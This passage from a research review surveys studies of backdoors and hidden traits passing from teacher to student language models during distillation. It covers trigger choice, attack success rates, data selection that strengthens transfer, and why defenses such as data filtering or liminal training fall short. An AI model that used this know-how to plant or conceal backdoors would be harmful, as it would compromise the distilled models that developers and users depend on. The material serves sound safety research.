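| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4% | 63.3% (45.3%) | 82.9% | 49.7% (1.7%) |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 20.7% (21.1%) | 89.8% | 68.6% (3.3%) |

The Llama 2 pair allows the most direct comparison with the older backdoors because the models and prompts were the same. The student's ASR was 25.3% with the common words and 2.0% with "SUDO".

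In two of the harmful-request results, the backdoor failed or nearly failed to transfer. The Mistral student gave harmful answers just as often without the trigger as with it, so it had lost some of its safety training but had not acquired a working backdoor. The Qwen student answered nearly half of the harmful requests without the trigger, and the trigger raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

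The French results are better evidence of inheritance. The paper gives no ASR for students of clean teachers, and stray words in a prompt could weaken any model's refusals. But a few English words in an English prompt are very unlikely to make a clean model answer in French. The Mistral result also shows that the teacher and student don't need to share starting weights, since different companies trained the two base models. (The French figures for the two Llama students are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

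### How much the attacker has to know

The attacker has to choose the trigger words before the user distills the model, and may guess wrong about which dataset the user will use. The table shows Llama 3.2 students whose teachers had trigger words taken from Alpaca. The other datasets are ShareGPT, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and public collections of programming and mathematics problems.

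| Distillation data | Harmful ASR | Harmful, no trigger | French ASR | French, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| ShareGPT | 7.8% | 2.2% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 8.9% | 2.3% | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 15.8% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* concludes that the backdoor often transfers even when the attacker guesses wrong. The French result on programming data supports this, and a simple explanation is that "given" is also common in programming problems. The harmful-request results are much weaker evidence. Students distilled from a clean teacher on ShareGPT or the programming data gave harmful answers 9% of the time without the trigger. Students of the backdoored teachers gave them 7.8% and 8.9% of the time with the trigger, so they were no more harmful than ordinary students. Their rates without the trigger were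 lower, probably because the attacker had also trained the teacher to refuse untriggered requests.

Choosing words from several datasets raises the attack's success rate on some and lowers it on others. When the words came from Alpaca, ShareGPT and the programming data, the harmful ASR rose from 7.8% to 59.9% on ShareGPT but fell from 23.9% to 16.9% on Alpaca. The testers inserted every candidate word into each request, so these prompts contained more stray words than before. Without a clean student tested on the same prompts, it's hard to know how much of the 59.9% comes from the disruption those extra words cause.

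The student doesn't need to see the full trigger for the backdoor to transfer. The trigger words chosen from ShareGPT alone never occur together in any of the four datasets, and neither do those chosen from the programming data. In both cases the backdoor still transferred when the user distilled on the dataset the words came from. The researchers also removed all Alpaca instructions that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The ASR rose as they did so, and most of the rise came from instructions with only one trigger word.

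This fits the idea that small differences in the teacher's probabilities can add up in the student. It also means searching the data for the complete trigger would find nothing. Removing the individual words would work better, but the user doesn't know which words they are, and they appear in a large share of ordinary prompts.

Single-word triggers also transferred poorly. Trigger words chosen from mathematics problems rarely worked on other data, and the French backdoor barely transferred to students distilled on mathematics. Even when the attacker drew words from all four datasets, the mathematics student's French ASR was only 0.8%.

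The harmful ASR on Alpaca ranged from 11% to 79% depending on the student's training settings, although the paper describes the attack as robust to these choices. In one comparison of students that trained only a small low-rank addition to their weights, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the ASR from 22.9% to 48.2%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 60% to 58%, so a user who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone would not notice the higher ASR.

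The October 2025 version of *Pay Attention to the Triggers* leaves defenses to future work. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, mentions a study of failure cases and potential defenses but gives no results.

### Sampled text and output probabilities

Many users can't obtain a teacher's probabilities and have to train on its text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text instead of probabilities makes a difference. They trained two teachers, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model labeled 4B, to refuse any request that contained the trigger. The students were either copies of the teacher's original base model or smaller models from the same family.

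They compared four channels, using two sets of prompts. One set was 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and the other was 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers. For each set, one student trained on the teacher's sampled text and another on the teacher's probabilities for the same text. The table shows how often the students refused requests containing a trigger made of three common words.

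| Student | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The base models refused at most 1.5% of these requests, so training on sampled text transferred almost none of the backdoor. Training on the teacher's probabilities transferred much of it with Dolly prompts but little with number prompts. The larger students refused more often, which could be because of their size or because they shared the teacher's starting weights.

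Other effects of the teacher's training could still transfer through the text. When the teacher had trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the small Qwen student scored 57.3% on that test after training on the teacher's Dolly answers, compared with 49.2% with a clean teacher. This suggests that a broad change to the teacher affects its ordinary writing more than a rule that applies only when a trigger is present does.

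However, the difference between training on text and training on probabilities may depend on the amount of data. When the teacher samples its text at a temperature of 1, a sampled token gives the student the same gradient on average as the full probabilities do, but with much more noise. Suppose a common word raises the chance that the teacher starts a refusal from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 3,000 responses, the expected number of refusals rises only from 0.3 to 3, which might be too few to affect the student. A student trained on the probabilities gets the raised figure with every prompt. Text might transfer the backdoor too if there were millions of responses, but Mansurov and colleagues didn't test a larger set.

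Training on text alone shows signs of a weak effect. Mansurov and colleagues measured how likely each student was to produce the teacher's exact refusal sentence after a trigger. For the larger Gemma student, the average log-probability per token was −3.20 before distillation, −1.38 after training on Dolly text and −0.58 after training on Dolly probabilities, or typical token probabilities of about 4%, 25% and 56%. Training on text therefore made the sentence much more likely without producing refusals. But the teacher's general style might account for some of this increase, since there are no matching figures for the students on clean prompts.

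### What exactly the students inherited

The high refusal rates include refusals in any wording. No student in any of the four channels produced the teacher's refusal sentence word for word. Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to count the refusals, and agreed with 49 of the 50 judgments they checked by hand.

The students' wording suggests that they had learned a broader rule than the attacker's. With the common-word trigger, many responded that they didn't understand the question, which is reasonable because the trigger adds three stray words to the sentence. Others objected to the trigger itself. One student refused to write a database query containing "BadMagic" because it wasn't a valid keyword, and another responded that 19152 might be a mistyped year. Perhaps these students had learned to refuse malformed requests in general, including triggered ones.

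Distilling on Dolly probabilities gave the larger Gemma student a refusal rate of 41.5% with the rare trigger "BadMagic" and 44% to 46% with two five-digit numbers, also rare triggers. This seems to contradict the finding that rare triggers don't transfer, but we can't tell how much the triggers contributed to these refusal rates. Mansurov and colleagues tested no other odd strings, and their backdoor experiments didn't include a student distilled from a clean teacher.

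Sumit and colleagues did test other strings, including on students whose data contained no triggered prompts. Their teachers refused 96% to 100% of requests containing "tq". After trigger-free distillation on both text and probabilities, their students gave the same refusal at most 2.4% of the time. Selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in all three model families. The result held even for students of the Qwen teachers that refused after almost any odd ending, presumably because ordinary prompts don't have such endings.

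The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the exact refusal, so they would have missed any refusals worded differently. By a similar measure, Mansurov and colleagues' students also scored zero. Sumit and colleagues' students were smaller than their teachers and started from different weights. Testing both sets of students with the same judge and control strings would show whether the results still disagree.

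### When the prompts contain a few triggers

In the main experiments of Sumit and colleagues, 5% of the prompts contain "tq", so the data is not trigger-free. The table gives selectivity, averaged over three runs, for their distilled students and for the students they trained without a teacher. For the second group, the clean prompts came with human-written answers.

| Family and trigger position | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
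|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end of request | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, end of request | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, end of request | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, random position | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, random position | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.537 | 0.098 |

For Llama and Gemma with the trigger at the end, the teacher added almost nothing to what the students learned from their own data. Tests with the trigger in the middle support this. The Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end had learned a broader rule and also refused 44% to 89% of requests with it in the middle, but their distilled students refused only 10% to 14% of those requests.

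The Qwen student needed the teacher, but possibly not for the backdoor. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities reached a selectivity of 0.398. Its refusals on triggered prompts were the same as those of the student without a teacher, so the difference in selectivity came from the responses to clean prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a student's own model family is easier for it to learn, which leaves more capacity for the few poisoned examples. If so, text from a clean Qwen teacher would help just as much.

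When the data are trigger-free, a student of a clean teacher is the more informative control. But users can't easily confirm that their data are trigger-free, and a small number of triggered prompts can transfer the backdoor. For Qwen with the trigger at the end, 60 triggered prompts out of 3,000 had almost no effect, but 150 gave the student a working backdoor.

Even fewer triggered prompts may be enough in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The data contain no target responses, so the student can learn what to do when the trigger appears only from the teacher. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, added 10 triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and a teacher of the same size, the ASR stayed near zero for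 eight passes through the data, then rose to about 67% by the sixteenth. When the teacher was larger than the student, 10 triggered prompts had almost no effect even after 16 passes.

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found attack success rates (ASRs) between 31.7% and 71.7% when 0.5% of about 10,000 prompts contained the trigger. They list 0% among their settings but state no ASR for any trigger rate below 0.5%. Luo and colleagues' lowest trigger rate is 1%. Neither study therefore shows whether on-policy distillation passes on a backdoor when the prompts are trigger-free.

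All of these results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers planted the backdoor and knew the trigger. None of the studies checked deployed students for inherited backdoors. Developers release distilled models, and Mansurov and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model's reasoning into smaller Qwen and Llama models. Anyone checking such a model for an inherited backdoor would first have to find the trigger.

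## Experiments on unrelated data when teacher and student are related

Developers often start a student language model from the same base model as its teacher, and trigger-free data may protect such a student less than a fresh one. The theorem on shared starting weights covers only the first small step of imitation, so several groups have tested full training runs on inputs unrelated to the behavior the teacher had learned. Most of their students start from the weights the teacher had before it learned that behavior, unlike Pang and colleagues' image students, which were partly reset.

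### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues devised the simplest of these tests, and others have repeated it. In Kitkana and Arora's version, the teacher and student have two hidden layers of 256 units and start from the same random weights. The teacher learns MNIST digits using ten of its outputs. Its three extra outputs have no target during this training, but they change anyway because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. The student then learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

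The student's training data included no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs, but the student classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

Li and colleagues ran the main control on a network with one hidden layer. A student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy on the digits, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%, about the same as an untrained student's 8.4%. The student learned the digits through its hidden layer, since training only that layer gave 73.1% accuracy and training only the extra outputs left accuracy at 8.4%. Random noise worked better than real digit images as training input, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating a wider range of the network's features. So when the starting weights are shared,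 choosing inputs far from the teacher's task doesn't necessarily make distillation safer.

The control with different starting weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Distillation doesn't train the student's outputs for the ten digits, so they keep their random starting weights. If those weights don't match the teacher's, the student will score about 10% even if its hidden layers have learned all the features the teacher uses to classify digits.

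Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, separated these effects by replacing one part of the shared initial weights at a time. When they gave the student new random hidden layers but kept the teacher's initial output layers, the student still learned digits if there were enough extra outputs. It did so even when the teacher was a fully connected network and the student a convolutional one. But when they replaced only the weights of the digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance however many extra outputs the student matched.

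In ordinary distillation, the student trains on the class outputs themselves, so its output layer can adapt to its own features. The 9.5% result therefore doesn't show that a fresh student would be safe. Hong and colleagues found that fresh students learned backdoors from unrelated image patches.

Kitkana and Arora also tried a defense called liminal training, which penalizes the student early in distillation for moving its outputs away from those of the starting model. The penalty then fades to zero. This defense reduced average digit accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Removing the part of each update that aligns with learning digits works much better, but calculating that part requires labeled digits, and a defender who doesn't know what the teacher is hiding has no equivalent labeled data.

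### A backdoor learned from number sequences

Learning to classify digits changes a network's response to almost every image, whereas a backdoor can be a much smaller change. The usual experiment with language models also involves a trait broader than a backdoor, such as a preference for cats. A teacher with that preference continues lists of numbers, and a student with the same base model trains on the results. In Li and colleagues' version, a Qwen2.5-7B student named the cat as its favorite animal in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the base model and 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. When the teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing numbers, its student chose the cat only 34.3% of the time.

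A student can learn a preference like this without learning when to apply it, but to inherit a backdoor it also has to learn the condition. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls* with Qwen3.5-9B. They trained teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The training set had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 without names. On average, the three teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, and they never did so on the others.

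Each teacher then continued 200,000 lists of numbers. The researchers removed any continuation that the original model would also have written. They scored the rest by how much more likely each was under the teacher than under the original model, and kept the top half, about 90,000.

The students started from the original Qwen3.5-9B and trained for 16 epochs to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences, so the students couldn't learn directly from the teacher's probabilities for French words.

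| Student | Names from the teacher's training | New female names | New prompt wording | Male name or no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Second | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Third | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% |

The table shows how often the students answered in French, with 400 questions per condition. For prompts with male names or no names, a language classifier labeled fewer than 0.1% of the answers as French, and a manual check found that none of those answers were in French.

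This is strong evidence that the condition passed to the students along with the behavior. The prompts with male names rule out both a general drift towards French and a reaction to names of any kind. The results with new female names show that the students had learned more than a list of words. Dubiński and colleagues don't report results for a student of a clean teacher, but a clean model is very unlikely to answer an English question in French only when the question mentions a woman.

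The backdoor was still much weaker in the students than in their teachers. Dubiński and colleagues also measured how much a female name, compared with a male one, shifted the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one. The shift averaged 42.1 in the teachers and 12.0 in the students.

### How sensitive the result is

Selecting the continuations most typical of the teacher probably made the transfer stronger. Someone distilling a suspect model would have no reason to do this, but an attacker who supplied the dataset could do it. Dubiński and colleagues don't report the same experiment without the selection.

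The result also depended on which weights they trained. They used LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can have. The main experiment used rank 8 and changed only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

When Dubiński and colleagues used rank 8 in all layers of both teacher and student, the French rate never exceeded 1.0%. Raising the student's rank to 32 didn't help, and rank 1 in all layers gave 3.5%. They suggest that transfer weakens as the number of trainable weights grows. But most of these comparisons changed the teacher as well as the student, so perhaps the new teachers' numbers contained less of the backdoor. Training students with different settings on the same teacher's numbers would help separate the two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that restricting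 LoRA to the attention layers isn't standard practice.

The backdoor also transferred when a student trained only on the numbers, without the teacher's probabilities, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. It answered in French on at most 17.0% of prompts with female names, and this rate had fallen to 8.5% two checkpoints later, when training ended. It never answered in French on prompts with male names or no names. This was a single student with a different kind of teacher, so the figures don't measure exactly how much the probabilities help. But they support the idea that Mansurov and colleagues found almost no transfer through text because 3,000 responses were too few.

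A small experiment posted on an online forum had a different outcome. Two researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to talk about owls when a prompt began with "mango". They removed any mention of owls or mangos from its trigger-free responses and trained students from the same base model on the rest. The students named owls as their favorite animal more often than control students did, but "mango" made this less likely. They seemed to have inherited the teacher's tendency to mention owls, but not its dependence on the trigger.

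However, the teacher sometimes discussed owls openly even when the prompt had no trigger, in responses that the filter then removed. The students may therefore have learned an ordinary preference that the teacher already had, and some hints of owls may have passed the filter. The effect also varied a lot between the other words tried in place of "mango", which suggests that the measurements were noisy. By contrast, Dubiński and colleagues' teachers never answered in French without a female name in the tests.

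### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a skill, rather than a backdoor, would transfer to a student with a different base model. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. The letter-counting score of a student with the same base rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A student based on Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

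This is weak evidence that a different base model blocks transfer. The test had eleven equally common answers, so chance accuracy was 9.1%, and Nemotron scored about that, whereas the Qwen student already had some skill at the task.

Tang and colleagues varied the relationship between teacher and student more systematically, using preferences for animals. Their Pythia models have 160 million parameters and their OLMo models 1 billion. In one set of experiments, the student trained on numbers generated by the teacher. The table shows how often, across many training settings, a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in that probability over the matched control among the successful students.

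| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
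| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, but it was far weaker when the teacher and student were different models. The medians leave out unsuccessful students, so the typical student in those pairs gained even less. There were exceptions. One Pythia student gained 61 points although it shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

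Shared starting weights seem to be only part of what makes models similar enough for strong transfer. For OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. In a small test with five Pythia models of 410 million parameters, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting weights. Two of the five models could both pass on and acquire the trait, a tendency to write about entertainment.

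The difference between related and unrelated models largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues had the student continue ordinary text and learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own base model.

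Much of this transfer occurred because the teacher gave bear-related words a higher probability even in text that didn't mention bears, and the student copied those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but didn't vanish. The same change nearly eliminated transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one. A backdoored teacher that slightly favors its target output on ordinary prompts could influence an unrelated student in the same way, but these experiments didn't include a backdoor.

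Tang and colleagues' students had also all learned language before distillation, so the results don't show what happens to a student that starts from random weights. The closest tests used copies of Pythia from different points in its 143,000 steps of pretraining as teachers and students. When trained on the teacher's probabilities, students from step 2,000 acquired almost none of the preference from teachers from later steps, but students from step 4,000 did acquire it.

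A student near its random starting weights may therefore be hard to influence in this way. But a new student has to learn language during distillation, and it could become easier to influence as it learns. Testing this would require distilling a language model from random weights to ordinary competence.

### How a condition could pass through numbers

One proposed explanation is that traits transfer mainly through divergence tokens, the occasional positions where teachers with different traits would write different next numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that training only on these tokens preserved transfer and leaving them out weakened it. In the paper's own analysis of two traits, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the total difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts. *Subliminal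 Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports a similar result for a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the transferred bias fourfold, to a level that could be noise.

The order of the numbers may not matter much in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that preserved only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Nobody has reported the same test for a backdoor.

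These findings help explain why Dubiński and colleagues' selection could matter, since the sequences most typical of the teacher are likely to contain many of its unusual choices. They don't explain how unusual numbers could teach a rule about names. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher and student share meaningless connections between behaviors and numbers. Training a model to answer in French after a female name also slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same base can reproduce those numbers by changing its weights in a similar way, and it learns the rule about names as a side effect. In a different model, the same numbers might be connected to some other change.

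*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains the transfer more specifically, in terms of steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. The paper calculates one as the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats". With this vector added and no instruction, the original model generated number data that passed on the preference. Removing the vector from the instructed teacher largely prevented transfer. If the vector couldn't make the original model prefer an animal, that preference generally didn't transfer.

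A fixed vector can carry a backdoor even though it is the same for every prompt, because its effect can depend on the rest of the model's activations. Suppose a model answers in French when an internal score exceeds 1. A female name adds 0.6 and the vector adds 0.7, so the score passes 1 only when both are present. If a student learns the vector at half strength, the same name brings the score to only 0.95. The student will then answer in French only when the prompt contains a female name and something else in it raises the score slightly. This would resemble the experiment's rates of 23.5% with a female name and 0.0% without one.

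Dubiński and colleagues' test without probabilities is evidence for this possibility. Its teacher was the original Qwen model with a steering vector added at the end of each prompt, and the student learned a conditional rule from it.

A single vector probably doesn't fully explain everything that transfers. Dubiński and colleagues optimized a vector directly for letter counting, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the vector scored 0.0% and the student 11.1%. They didn't test whether a single vector could reproduce what the students of the fine-tuned teachers learned about names.

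Students can also inherit only part of what a teacher does. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), some teachers had instructions to love cats and others to hate them. Students of the cat-hating teachers mainly learned the topic. They still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The students in the forum experiment may have picked up owls without the "mango" condition for a similar reason.

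A student's behavior can even come to depend on a condition that its teacher's behavior never depended on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves. During training, each prompt followed a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same system prompt, a student named wolves 97.9% of the time. With Qwen's usual system prompt, the rate was 0.9%, although the teacher's preference was unrelated to either system prompt.

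In students trained with Qwen's own system prompt, Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the word "Qwen". Turning off the trained addition to the weights at that word alone removed most of the preference. A test of a distilled model that leaves out the system prompt used in distillation could therefore miss an inherited behavior, even when the tester knows the teacher's trigger. Nief and colleagues also found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when training updated all the weights. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect, but that is too broad, because Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia without LoRA.
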